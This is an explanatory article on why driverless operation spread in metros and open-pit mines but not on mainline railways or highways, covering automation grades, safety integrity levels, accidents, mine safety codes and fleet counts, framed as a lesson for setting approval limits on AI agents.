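# Why some transport systems run without anyone on board and others do not, and what this teaches about limits for AI agents

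## What counts as full autonomy, and where does each industry stand?

Driverless transport is the operation of trains, trucks, cranes and other heavy machines with nobody on board. It began with metros in 1981 and has spread to open-pit mines, container terminals and some American highways. In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto runs iron-ore trains with no crew. The first, in July 2018, carried about 28,000 tonnes of ore some 280 km to port, according to Mining Weekly's *Rio Tinto autonomous train makes first delivery 280 km away*. But a freight train in the United States must normally carry two people, under a federal rule that a divided appeals court upheld in August 2026, according to Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*. The Australian train is heavier than most American ones, so size can't explain the crew requirement.

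A similar question now comes up for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other systems. An agent might find a bug in a company's software, fix it, test the fix and release the new version to customers, and someone has to decide which of those steps it may take without a person's approval. Transport engineers and regulators have made comparable decisions for decades, and they use more exact terms than the everyday word "driverless".

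*Full autonomy* means that a vehicle needs no one on board to operate safely, though people may supervise it from elsewhere. A train carrying passengers and a ticket inspector can be fully autonomous, but not if it relies on a driver to brake when someone steps onto the track, even if the driver does nothing else.

### Grades for trains, levels for trucks

Rail engineers use a scale called the Grades of Automation (GoA). Each grade depends on how the basic functions of running a train are split between staff and the control system, according to *Automated metros* by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP).

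- **GoA 0:** A driver drives by sight, as on a tram in street traffic.
- **GoA 1:** A driver still drives, but with *automatic train protection*, equipment that enforces speed limits and safe distances by braking the train. If the driver misses a red signal, the brakes come on anyway.
- **GoA 2:** The system accelerates the train and stops it at the next platform. A driver stays in the cab to watch the track, usually works the doors, and takes over when something fails. London's Victoria line has had automatic driving with a person in the cab since 1968.
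- **GoA 3:** Nobody has to sit in the cab. An attendant elsewhere on the train looks after the doors and can drive in an emergency, as on London's Docklands Light Railway.
- **GoA 4:** The train needs no staff on board. The system handles the doors as well, and a control room deals with emergencies.

The big step is from GoA 2 to GoA 3, when there is no longer a person watching the track from the front of the train. Either a barrier along the platform edge then has to keep passengers from falling onto the track, or a sensor has to stop the train when someone does.

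The usual scale for road vehicles comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 to 5. At Levels 0 to 2, a person drives or at least watches the road the whole time. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving, including watching the traffic and reacting to it. Levels 3, 4 and 5 differ in what happens when the system fails or meets conditions it can't handle.

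At Level 3 the system asks a person to take over. In an earlier edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016), the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, so the driver can look away from the road but can't sleep. Under the 2021 revision, the vehicle may make a controlled stop if the driver never responds (Open Road Law Blog, 2021). At Level 4 the system must handle its own failures and reach a safe state without help, but only within stated limits, such as certain highways. Level 5 removes those limits, and none of the five industries compared here operates at that level.

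The numbers on the two scales don't match. A GoA 2 driver must watch the track throughout, so the job is closer to Level 2 than to Level 3. GoA 4 is nearest to Level 4, because a driverless metro train works only on its own line. GoA 3 has no real counterpart on the road, since the attendant isn't watching the track and may be at the far end of the train. Another difference matters more in practice, which is that GoA 4 describes a train running without staff on board, while Level 4 describes what the software can do, and a Level 4 truck may well have someone in the cab.

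Neither scale measures reliability. Railways use a separate one for that, the Safety Integrity Level (SIL), which limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. At the strictest level, SIL 4, the tolerable rate is below one failure in 100 million hours of operation. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the train maker Alstom, gives the Copenhagen metro as an example. Its functions for setting routes and controlling speed are at SIL 4, and its doors are at SIL 3. The paper also reports that railways do not yet use AI in safety-critical functions, partly because AI models are typically designed for 80 to 99% accuracy. Comparing accuracy per decision with failures per hour is rough, but the gap is very large. A driverless metro and a driverless truck thus have very little technology in common, though both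 can count as fully autonomous. The metro's automation is mostly conventional programmed signalling on a closed track, while the truck depends on machine learning to recognise what is in front of it.

### Domains, safe states and safety cases

An *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated set of conditions for which engineers designed a system. These can include geography, traffic, speed and type of road (ANSI, 2018), as well as time, weather and task. Domains can be narrow. In the autumn of 2025 Aurora, a Pittsburgh company that runs driverless trucks in the American Southwest, had opened a route from Fort Worth to El Paso but was still validating the return trip, Trucking Dive reported. It had started driving at night just that August.

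The idea also applies to systems that don't move. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe a model for detecting weld defects in photographs. Experts defined its domain as a range of image brightness, a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and a shift of the piece by up to 5 millimetres.

A *minimal risk condition* is the safe state a system brings itself to when it fails or leaves its domain, such as a truck stopped on the shoulder. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous. A truck that stops in a live lane, for example, may still be hit from behind. Stopping is usually less risky on rails because the signalling keeps other trains away, though a crowded train stuck in a tunnel can still be dangerous.

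*Segregation* means keeping people and uncontrolled vehicles out of the space where the machine moves, for example by fencing off the part of a container yard where automated cranes work. It is hardest where many parties use the same route. A *mainline railway*, unlike a metro, is a network that different kinds of trains, and often several operators, share. For example, an express and a freight train carrying stone may use the same track ten minutes apart.

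A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Kodiak, a competitor of Aurora, announced in September 2026 that its safety case for driverless long-haul trucks was 93% complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). That figure measures how much of the work the company has finished, not the probability that the trucks are safe.

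### Who drives, who is on board and who supervises

Who drives, who is on board, and who supervises from elsewhere can vary independently, though people often treat them as one question. The industry has separate names for the people involved.

A *safety driver* sits in the driver's seat and must take over when the automated system makes a mistake. California requires a period of testing with a driver, and Aurora (2026) announced in July that it had applied to begin this testing. An *observer* rides in an autonomous truck but has no driving task. Some of Aurora's trucks carry observers at a manufacturer's request. A *remote operator* monitors, advises or controls the machine from elsewhere. At a container terminal, a remote operator in an office may guide a crane through the last metre as it lowers a box onto a truck.

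Although the crane's cab is empty, a person in an office drives it for that last metre, and remote control of this kind isn't full autonomy. On Rio Tinto's railway, by contrast, staff in Perth, 1,500 km away, set the route, and then computers on the train and in the operations centre take over, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. People supervise the train but don't drive it. Since 2021, SAE International has made the same distinction for road vehicles, with separate terms for remote driving and remote assistance, which means giving advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself.

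Aurora's trucks are harder to classify. The company began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. A couple of weeks later PACCAR, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked for observers in the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Trucking Dive reported that PACCAR asked because it was concerned about prototype parts. The software still drove, but with a person in the cab. TribLive described how Aurora's staff also monitored trips remotely.

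Whether that was full autonomy depends on whether safety required the observer. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) uses the phrase "partner-requested observer", which suggests that Aurora thought safety did not require one. PACCAR has been more cautious, and its chief executive said in July 2026 that the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks. An empty cab would be better evidence than either company's wording. Aurora designed its second fleet, made up of trucks from another manufacturer, International, to run without observers, and it had the first of these on the road by the end of July.

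### The five industries in 2026

Metros have the longest record and the best statistics. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) counted 2,279 km of GoA 4 line in 60 cities at the end of 2023, or 11% of the world's metro length. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* reports another count for the same year, by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger, of 1,686 km, or 9%. Different definitions may explain the gap, as the larger count includes some monorails and people movers. Railway PRO's *Study* cites a total of over 2,300 km from the operator RATP Dev. By either 2023 count, trains on about nine-tenths of the world's metro length still carry staff.

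Mines and container terminals are harder to place on a scale. SAE's levels cover only road vehicles, so "comparable to Level 4" is a loose description of a driverless mine truck. Rio Tinto's railway is also hard to classify because it is a private line serving one company's mines, which puts it outside the definition of a mainline railway. It is still a large system. The Western Australian Government's *McGowan Government congratulates Rio Tinto on AutoHaul* describes a 1,700 km network on which trains 2.4 km long carry ore from 16 mines. Full autonomy on shared networks is still a subject of research.

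| Industry | Usual automation level | First driverless commercial service | Present scale of driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metros | GoA 1 or 2, with a driver | 1981 | 2,279 km in 60 cities at the end of 2023 (UITP) |
| Open-pit mines | Drivers in most haul trucks; driverless trucks comparable to Level 4 | 2008, at a copper mine in Chile | More than 2,000 haul trucks |
| Container terminals | Operators on most machines; unmanned cranes and carriers at automated terminals, with remote operators | 1993, in Rotterdam | Several dozen terminals, a small minority of the total |
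| Mainline railways | Mostly GoA 1, with a driver | None on a shared network; 2018 on Rio Tinto's private ore railway | The ore railway's 1,700 km (Western Australian Government) |
| Long-haul trucks | Level 2 or below, with a driver | Spring 2025, in Texas | 25 Aurora trucks in July 2026, only a handful of them from the new fleet (Transport Topics) |

Staffed machines are still the norm in all five industries, but the alternative is more established in some than in others. A city planning a new metro line, or a company planning a large mine, can buy a driverless system with a long operating record. A haulage company can't yet buy a driverless system with such a record. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026. About a dozen human drivers cover that distance in four or five months. Aurora said in July that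 it would have 200 driverless trucks operating by the end of the year.

### Four candidate explanations

One possible explanation for the unevenness is the physical environment. A metro, by UITP's definition, has an exclusive right-of-way, while a truck on an interstate shares the road with other drivers and animals such as deer.

Liability might also matter. In a mine, one company may own the truck and the road and employ most of the people nearby. On a highway, a person hit by a truck probably has no connection to its owner, and the owner, the manufacturer and the software developer may blame one another.

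Institutions, including regulators, courts, unions and technical standards bodies, also play a part. The American crew rule is one example, and California offers another. Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

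The last possible explanation is cost, which doesn't clearly favour rail or road. Rio Tinto spent $940 million automating its railway to replace drivers who could each move 28,000 tonnes at a time. A truck driver moves perhaps 20 tonnes, so automation should save far more labour per tonne on the road. But driverless trucks are expensive to develop, and Aurora lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million in the second quarter of 2026.

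The four are hard to separate. A fence, for example, changes the environment, but someone also has to pay for it, a regulator may have required it, and after an accident a court may ask why it had a gap.

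## How did metros come to run without drivers, and why have most lines not followed?

By 1979, trains on 90% of the Paris metro network drove themselves, according to RATP Group's *Vous faciliter la ville avec le métro automatique* (2025), a brochure from the city's metro operator. Each train still had a driver in the cab to handle the doors, watch the track and deal with anything unexpected. The city opened its first high-capacity line with no staff on board, Line 14, in 1998. Holding the right speed and stopping in the right place had been easier to automate than the driver's other tasks, and much of what sets a driverless metro apart is there to handle those tasks.

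### What took over from the driver

A driverless train first has to work out where it is. It typically measures distance by counting wheel turns, correcting the result each time it passes a beacon on the track. On most driverless lines it then radios its position to a computer responsible for that stretch of line. The computer combines this with the positions of other trains and the setting of the points, and sends back a limit the train may not pass. A safety unit on board works out how fast the train can travel and still stop before the limit, as slides by RATP (2016) show, and applies the brakes if the train goes faster. The exchange repeats as long as the train is running.

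Engineers call this communications-based train control. At the end of 2018 it covered 72% of the length of the world's driverless metros, according to UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018*. Older signalling divides the track into fixed sections and allows only one train at a time into each. Siemens Mobility's *Renewal and extension of line 14 in Paris* explains that with radio control, the protected space moves with the train. The next train can therefore follow more closely. On Paris Line 1, trains can run as little as 85 seconds apart.

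The software that drives the train is separate from the automatic train protection, which stops the train if the driving software accelerates too hard or brakes too late. Only the protection has to meet the strictest safety standard, and its task is fairly simple, since it compares the train's speed and position with known limits.

Where a platform has a barrier, the train has to stop with its doors opposite the barrier's doors. Both sets open together, and the train can't leave until both have closed and locked. China's transport ministry, 交通运输部, also requires tests of less obvious functions before a fully automatic line may open. One test checks that if staff have locked a faulty train door, the platform door opposite stays shut too. Another covers protection against someone getting caught in the gap between the train and the platform doors.

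The Chinese tests also cover starting a parked train, monitoring and controlling it remotely, responding to a passenger's emergency call and handling wet rails. When a train breaks down between stations, the control room tries to reset the faulty equipment or bring the train slowly to the next platform. If neither works, staff must go to the train or another train must push it. Evacuation onto the track is the last resort, because the control room must first cut the power and stop other trains nearby.

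A driver can deal with many of these problems faster. *Examining the Impact of Metro Expansion and Automation on Driver Resources*, by Shinde and Marinov, reviews research on the less visible work of metro drivers. When a passenger pulls an emergency handle without good reason, the driver checks the train and resets the handle. Drivers also respond to jammed doors, report people on the track and may have to lead an evacuation. A driverless line needs cameras, intercoms and mobile staff to do the same work from a distance. Delay matters because incidents may escalate faster if passengers feel that nobody is looking after them, according to *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP's international subsidiary, RATP Dev.

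### How metros keep the track clear

Driverless metros are designed so that people and objects are seldom on the track, because none of this equipment replaces a driver's eyes in general. At the end of 2018, UITP found platform screen doors at 77% of stations on driverless lines, and at 87% of those built in the previous ten years. These are glass walls along the platform edge with doors that open only when a train has stopped behind them. The stations were split almost evenly between underground and elevated, and people have few places to wander onto the track in a tunnel or on a viaduct.

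Most other stations rely on intrusion detection. In Nuremberg, sensors monitor the track bed beside the platform, and trains stop if something large enough falls in. The system doesn't have to tell a suitcase from a child, because neither should be there. A truck can't follow the same rule, because many things are allowed on a road and it can't stop for all of them. This is why metros could run without drivers decades before computers could reliably recognise pedestrians.

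Some driverless trains also have a bar ahead of the front wheels that triggers the brakes when it hits something. The bar limits the damage but can't prevent the collision. A metro also can't keep everyone off the track all the time, because maintenance workers have to go there. Segregation therefore depends on procedures as well as walls, and the Chinese tests include a check on how the system protects people working in the automated area.

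Chinese regulators also expect driverless lines to break down less often. Under 交通运输部's *城市轨道交通初期运营前安全评估规范*, any new line needs at least three months of trial running, including 20 days on its opening timetable. A conventional line must average at least 50,000 train-kilometres per service failure, and a fully automatic line at least 100,000. Limits on train, signalling and platform-door faults are also about 20% stricter for fully automatic lines. The difference makes sense because a fault that a driver could clear in two minutes can hold up a driverless line for much longer.

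### How far driverless metros have spread

According to UITP, 13 cities had driverless lines in 2000, with a total length of 205 km. By the end of 2018, 42 cities had 1,026 km, and UITP expected another 2,000 km within five years. That forecast was too high, since the larger of the two counts for the end of 2023 was 2,279 km.

The more recent total of over 2,300 km, from RATP Dev's 2026 study, is almost certainly too low, because it includes only 1,000 km for China. The country's metro association, 中国城市轨道交通协会, counted nearly twice as much in *2026年上半年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026). On 30 June 2026, mainland China had 71 fully automatic lines in 25 cities, totalling 2,074 km, of which 1,925 km ran at GoA 4. RATP Dev's figures for the rest of the world add up to nearly 1,400 km. Adding China's 1,925 km gives about 3,300 km, close to the 3,400 km that UITP and Roland Berger had forecast for 2030, according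 to Trackopedia. This estimate is rough, partly because the Chinese figure includes some suburban and rubber-tyred lines. If metros worldwide have kept growing at their recent pace, about one-seventh of their length is now driverless.

Most of the recent growth in driverless lines is in China, and very little of it comes from converting existing lines. 中国城市轨道交通协会's annual report, *城市轨道交通2025年度统计和分析报告* (2026), implies that China had 167 km of fully automatic line at the end of 2020. In 2025 it opened 499 km, more than half of the urban rail opened that year. Fully automatic lines still make up only 16% of the country's urban rail length, because most of the network is older. A city that built its metro in 2010 had good reason to hire drivers, and it has less reason to convert the line while it still works.

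### Converting a line that already has drivers

Converting an existing line to run without drivers usually requires new signalling, new or rebuilt trains and protection at the platform edge. In 2018 UITP expected conversions, all of them in Europe, to account for less than 7% of the growth in the length of driverless lines over the next decade. The main difficulty is that the line has to stay open during the work. RATP Dev notes that many metros run for close to 20 hours a day, so installers compete with maintenance crews for the few hours left at night.

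Nuremberg and Paris introduced driverless trains in different ways. Nuremberg opened a new driverless line, the U3, in 2008 and ran it partly over the tracks of the existing U2, where trains still had drivers. The two kinds of train shared that section for more than a year, while driverless trains gradually took over the U2. The city used track sensors instead of platform doors, which avoided the cost of the doors and the need to fit them to platforms not designed to carry their weight.

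Paris chose platform doors. It first converted Line 1, its oldest and busiest line, with 750,000 passengers a day. RATP Group carried out 13,500 pieces of work, mostly at night, and completed the change in 2012 without a major interruption to service. During the changeover, driverless trains shared the line with trains that had drivers.

Paris converted Line 4 next, between 2016 and December 2023. Each of the 1,062 platform doors had to work when trains started the morning after it was installed. Driverless and conventional trains shared the line for the last 15 months. The project cost about €480 million, according to RailTech's *Paris metro line 4 fully embraces automation*, and the line is only about 14 km long.

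Neither Paris nor Nuremberg laid off its drivers. In Paris, Line 1 drivers could transfer to other lines or move into supervisory jobs. Nuremberg retrained drivers as service staff and still needed drivers on its U1 line. RATP Dev describes similar arrangements as normal for conversions, along with moves into maintenance and plans that let older drivers work until retirement. Reassigning drivers is much easier in a large network, which has vacancies on its other lines. A city with a single metro line would have to find different work for all its drivers at once, or wait for them to retire.

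### Why most lines keep their drivers

Conversion is slow even in Paris, where the operator is good at it. By 2027 RATP Group expects to run five fully driverless lines in the region, but ten will still be at GoA 2 and one at GoA 1. Line 13 is the next to be converted. An article in Metro Rail Today gave 2032 as the expected date for its full automation, but RATP Group now says 2035. The line's new trains will arrive in 2027 and have drivers at first.

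The London Underground still has drivers on all its lines, although trains on several of them, including the Victoria, Jubilee and Northern, drive themselves between stations. Most of the older deep tunnels are barely wider than the trains and have no walkway. If a train gets stuck, passengers have to climb down from its end and walk along the track, with the driver to lead them. Many old platforms are curved, which leaves uneven gaps and makes platform doors harder to fit. The drivers' unions also oppose driverless operation, so it's hard to know how much of the decision to keep drivers is due to the tunnels.

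Full autonomy also adds less to a line that already has automatic driving, because its trains already run close together and brake efficiently. The operator mainly gains lower staffing costs and more freedom to change the timetable at short notice. RATP Dev quotes UITP's estimate that fully automated metros cost 15 to 30% less to operate. But driverless lines tend to be newer, with modern trains and stations, so automation may not account for the whole saving. In RATP Dev's study, a World Bank transport specialist similarly attributes passenger satisfaction to the whole package rather than to automation alone.

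The cost of converting a line depends heavily on timing. Transport authorities often begin a conversion when their trains need replacing or their signalling has become obsolete, according to RATP Dev. Trains and signalling last for decades, and an operator who has just bought both has little reason to replace them. UITP counted over 140 lines opened in the 1970s and 1980s that were reaching the age for major renewal, so more opportunities to convert are coming. Madrid is converting Line 6, according to Community of Metros' *Metro Automation*. In Paris, RATP's then chief executive, Jean Castex, proposed full automation for Lines 7 and 8, partly because their trains were ageing and partly because drivers were hard to recruit.

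RATP replaced the entire control system of its driverless Line 14 in 2024, after 26 years, in a programme that included 2,500 hours of tests. Digital equipment tends to become obsolete faster than rails or tunnels, so some of the money an operator saves on drivers later goes to software and spare parts.

### Accidents and reliability

On 24 May 2021, two trains collided head-on in a tunnel on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line, which normally runs without drivers. The collision injured more than 200 people. One train was carrying passengers under automatic control. The other was empty, and an employee was driving it after a fault. Investigators found that the employee had driven it in the wrong direction.

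Manual driving was therefore the immediate cause, but automation also played some part. Every driverless metro needs a way to move a train that its computers can no longer control. Safety then depends much more on people following instructions, and staff on a driverless line get little practice at driving. A metro that is very safe in normal service may be least safe when staff are dealing with a fault.

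Automatic equipment has also caused serious accidents. In Osaka in 1993, a driverless train on the Nanko Port Town line failed to stop at the terminus and hit the buffers, injuring about 200 people. In January 2022, an elderly passenger died after getting caught at the platform doors on Shanghai's automated Line 15. Platform doors prevent falls, but they create a gap beside the train in which someone can get trapped. On a conventional train, the driver might notice a trapped passenger.

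These are rare events for systems that carry millions of people a day. It's harder to say whether driverless metros are safer than modern metros with drivers. RATP Dev credits them with "a high level of safety" but gives no accident rates, and it has an interest in selling its experience. Many of the benefits probably come from platform doors, which also work on lines with drivers. RATP recorded no trespassing on Line 4 in 2024, after the doors went in.

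The evidence on reliability is better, though most of it comes from operators. Peak-hour service on Line 4 rose from 91% of the planned level to 102%, which means RATP could run more trains than it had scheduled. Line 14 has exceeded its contractual target of 99.5% at peak hours every month since its renewal. Both lines got new equipment at the same time, so these figures can't show how much of this was due to removing the driver, but they do show that a busy line can run reliably without one.

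### The people who remain

Staffing a train's cab for 20 hours a day takes 140 hours of work a week. Allowing for breaks, holidays and training, that is about five drivers for each train in service. A driverless line doesn't need those drivers, but it needs controllers, maintenance engineers, software and cybersecurity specialists, and staff who can reach a stopped train quickly. Some employees combine several jobs. RATP Dev, for example, describes teams that help passengers, oversee stations, carry out light maintenance and respond to incidents.

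The number of staff who remain varies a lot between cities, because some operators staff every station and others move small teams between stations. Most of the workforce probably stays, since operating savings are 15 to 30% and part of that comes from energy and better use of trains. Some staff are there mainly to reassure passengers. An executive at the engineering firm AECOM told RATP Dev that Americans can feel insecure on a train with no staff, and that more demonstration projects would help.

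The operator also depends less on any particular group of employees. During the Covid-19 pandemic, RATP cut capacity by up to half outside peak hours, while Lines 1 and 14 kept their normal service. Both lines also usually keep running when Paris's drivers strike. That makes driverless trains attractive to transport authorities and gives drivers' unions a reason to resist them even when nobody would lose a job.

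## How do driverless mine trucks share a site with people?

A driverless metro keeps almost everyone off its track, but an open-pit mine can't keep people off its roads. Excavator operators, surveyors, mechanics and the drivers of the water carts that spray the roads to keep dust down all work where the haul trucks run. A common haul truck, Komatsu's 930E, carries 290 tonnes and weighs over 500 tonnes when full. Mines have run trucks like this without drivers since 2008, mainly by controlling where the trucks go and who may come near them.

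### From the excavator to the dump

A haul truck repeats a short cycle, which *Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-inspired Adaptive Direct Policy Guidance for Truck Dispatching* (2025) describes. At the start of a shift, the truck sends a request to the dispatch system, which assigns it a loading site. Once loaded, it requests a destination, usually a crusher for ore or a dump for waste rock. It tips its load there and returns for another. Most mines still pair trucks with a particular excavator, but software can also plan for the whole fleet. *Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining* (2023) describes a program that adjusts the speeds of all the trucks together, so that fewer have to stop at intersections or queue to load.

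A driverless truck needs an exact map. Surveyors record the roads, intersections, loading areas and dumps, and staff then release routes for use in the control system. The truck follows its route by satellite positioning, and corrections from a fixed receiver on site cut the usual error from metres to centimetres. The map needs constant updating because the excavators move as they dig.

The control system also reserves the stretch of road ahead of each truck, much as metro signalling protects the track around a train. Driverless trucks can therefore avoid each other without having to detect each other, but the reservation doesn't stop a human driver who is unaware of it.

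Loading brings the trucks closest to people. The excavator operator typically marks a stopping point, and the truck reverses to it. According to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly, mines had to make an exception for excavators when separating people from driverless machines, because no manufacturer had automated loading. Some mines have since moved the operator out of the cab. The Chinese company CiDi sells driverless trucks with remotely operated excavators, and its chief executive told Cooper (2026), in *Autonomous mining's next challenge*, that this was its most popular combination.

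Trucks also detect obstacles such as fallen rocks with sensors, including radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Some trucks also have infrared cameras. According to *Scenario Engineering for Autonomous Transportation* (2024), such sensors allow work to continue around the clock. But they are a last safeguard against collisions, because a truck travelling at 40 km/h covers 11 metres every second and needs a long distance to stop.

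Finally, each truck needs a radio link to the control system. If the link fails, the truck stops, which is its minimal risk condition. Stopping is much safer at a mine than on a highway, because the control system can hold back other driverless trucks and the control room can warn human drivers.

### How the mine controls everyone else

A mine owner can decide who enters the area where driverless trucks work and what those people must do there. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, recommends controlled entry and exit points, signs and protection around the perimeter. It also suggests separate roads for light vehicles. A driver typically has to call the control room before entering, and staff check that the vehicle shows up on their screens.

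Each vehicle with a driver carries a transponder, a device that reports its position by radio, so the control system can locate it. The mining company Fortescue told Australia's Mining Monthly that it admits only specially fitted vehicles and people trained to drive them. The control system sets a protected zone, or "safety bubble", around each of these vehicles and keeps driverless trucks out of it. If a vehicle loses contact, the system no longer has a reliable position for it, so nearby trucks stop. Some vehicles also have a screen that shows the driver where the trucks are about to go.

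Traffic rules make human drivers more predictable as well. A mine may ban overtaking, set a speed limit of 25 km/h and put signals at busy intersections. Under the Western Australian code, everyone on site should learn about the hazards of driverless machines. Even an emergency crew should get a briefing from the automation team before entering the site, and may need an escort.

A mine can require its employees to fit transponders to their vehicles and take a course on driverless trucks, and it can dismiss an employee who refuses. A highway authority can't require this of every motorist. Companies that run driverless trucks on private oilfield roads have some of the same advantages as mines.

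Mines rarely separate driverless trucks from people completely, and some mix traffic on a large scale. In 2024, CiDi put 56 driverless trucks to work among roughly 500 vehicles with drivers at a coal mine in north-west China, according to Cooper. This suggests driverless trucks don't need a separate pit, but the account comes from CiDi and includes no accident rate.

Western Australia leaves many of these choices to the mine. The 2015 code required a company to submit a plan that covered the system's limits, its safety functions and what would happen if it failed. Automation should be at least as safe as a staffed operation, even when communications fail. A mine could use a different method from the code's if it was equally safe, but a court could treat the code as evidence of what precautions were practicable. Mine operators and equipment manufacturers helped write the code. Peter O'Loughlin,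 a senior mines inspector in the state, argued that detailed rules would hold back the technology. The state later began revising the code to reflect newer safety law and equipment.

### Accidents and near misses

In 2014 a driverless truck hit a water cart at BHP's Jimblebar iron-ore mine in Western Australia, slightly injuring the cart's driver. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a control-room operator on the night shift had directed the truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The water cart was coming the other way. The loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground or told drivers that trucks would turn there. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time. The cart had a screen for following the truck's path, but its driver wasn't fully aware of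 where the truck was going.

The driver and the truck were in effect using different maps. WorkSafe WA blamed poor management of changes to the roads in the control system. The following year, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *SAFETY*, the state approved its code, which calls for formal approval of such changes before they take effect. Another remedy is to use driverless water carts, which Komatsu and Caterpillar, the two established manufacturers of driverless haul trucks, have both developed.

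WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss in 2021 that better maps would not have prevented. A trailer that provided radio coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. Two workers went to recover them, believing the trucks had lost their radio link and couldn't move by themselves. But the trucks still had a link, and had stopped only because nearby vehicles had lost theirs and the safety bubbles around those vehicles were holding the trucks in place. As the workers were about to climb aboard, someone deactivated the last of those vehicles. Its bubble disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One worker got into a cab and took control, and the other got out of the way.

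The workers didn't check the trucks' lights, which showed that the trucks were only paused. The sensors also failed to detect a person about to board. WorkSafe WA noted that staff could override critical safety functions, and that earlier communication faults might have made the workers less wary. The safe procedure would have been to suspend the trucks before anyone approached.

Something similar happened at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, according to Australia's Mining Monthly. Communications failed while a truck was in position near an excavator, so the excavator's operator lowered the bucket and got out. As the operator returned to the cab, communications came back and the truck reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. The state's mines inspectorate told mines to review how they restart after an outage. Its chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects,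 but a truck that can reverse towards a person on foot while working as intended may still be badly designed. A union representative wanted a stricter rule that no vehicle should operate while a worker is on the ground nearby.

At both mines the trucks stopped correctly, and the danger came when they started again. A stopped truck is safe to approach only if people can tell what is keeping it stopped and can prevent it from moving. The congress paper *Track 8* cites a review of Australian incidents between 2010 and 2021 that also found problems with communication and workload, and too much trust in the machines.

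Driverless trucks have hit each other too. In March 2019 two collided at Jimblebar at 27 and 14 km/h, and BHP blamed roads made slick by heavy rain. Nobody was nearby. Mining Technology noted that the state's code gave no specific guidance on heavy rain, only a general suggestion to suspend work in bad weather. Reserving road for a truck doesn't help much if it slides out of its lane, so the mine also has to decide when the roads are too wet to keep the trucks running.

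### Are the trucks safer and more productive?

Most of the claims come from companies that make or own the trucks. In *Milestone* (2022), Caterpillar stated that its driverless trucks had travelled nearly 200 million km in nine years without a lost-time injury, meaning one that keeps someone off work. This measure leaves out near misses and minor injuries. The collision with the water cart at Jimblebar, one of the first two mines to use Caterpillar's system, could easily have killed the cart's driver, but it would not count against this record if the driver missed no work.

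The trucks probably improve safety. They have no driver who could get tired, be injured in a crash or be exposed to dust and vibration. Ordinary mine traffic is also dangerous. Western Australia issued a new code for all mine roads in August 2026 after deaths and near misses, according to Inside State Government's *New Code of Practice released for WA mining sector safety*. But the companies' claims don't include a comparison of injury rates at similar mines with and without truck drivers. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a University of Queensland white paper, warned that automation creates new kinds of failure and that existing guidelines pay too little attention to how people and machines work together.

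The best-known figures on output are from Rio Tinto. Rollins reports in the trade journal Skillings that the company's driverless trucks in Western Australia each worked about 700 hours a year more than its conventional trucks, or nearly two extra hours a day, at about 15% lower cost. This is plausible because the driverless trucks don't have to stop for meals or shift changes, and they drive more consistently. But the comparison is old and comes from a single company with long, repetitive routes.

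Tonnage totals are less informative. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reported that 78 converted trucks at the Roy Hill mine had moved more than 500 million tonnes. This shows that a mine can depend on driverless trucks for its production, though trucks with drivers might have moved as much.

### How many trucks are working?

The research company GlobalData publishes the most widely used count of autonomous mining trucks. Mining Technology reported the company's figures for 2024 and 2025, and the latest are in GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026*. The report's public summary gives a separate figure only for China.

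| | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
| Australia | 927 | 1,024 | – |
| Canada | – | 344 | – |
| Chile | – | 208 | – |
| World | 2,080 | 3,832 | 5,684 |

In 2025 Mining Technology expected the total to approach 5,000 by the end of 2030, but it passed 5,000 within a year. Nearly all of the growth was in China; the rest of the world added only about 100 trucks between July 2025 and July 2026. Chinese coal mines are opening and expanding quickly, and CiDi's chief executive told Cooper that the government sets targets for the share of driverless equipment in particular regions.

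The 2026 figure of 5,684 includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment to run without a driver but may still have one. The number of trucks working with nobody on board is therefore lower, though probably still in the thousands.

Companies' own totals are even harder to compare. Komatsu had commissioned 1,000 of its largest driverless trucks by April 2026, according to Mining Connection's *Komatsu Commissions Its 1,000th Ultra-class Autonomous Haul Truck* (2026). CiDi had shipped more than 1,900 by the end of June. Skillings (2026) reported that EACON, another Chinese company, said in August it had delivered more than 3,000, and that the manufacturer Tonly had a contract for 800. The first three figures add up to more than GlobalData's worldwide count, even without Caterpillar's trucks. Some shipped trucks may not have started work, and others may have been retired. Two companies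 may also count the same truck if one built it and the other supplied the software.

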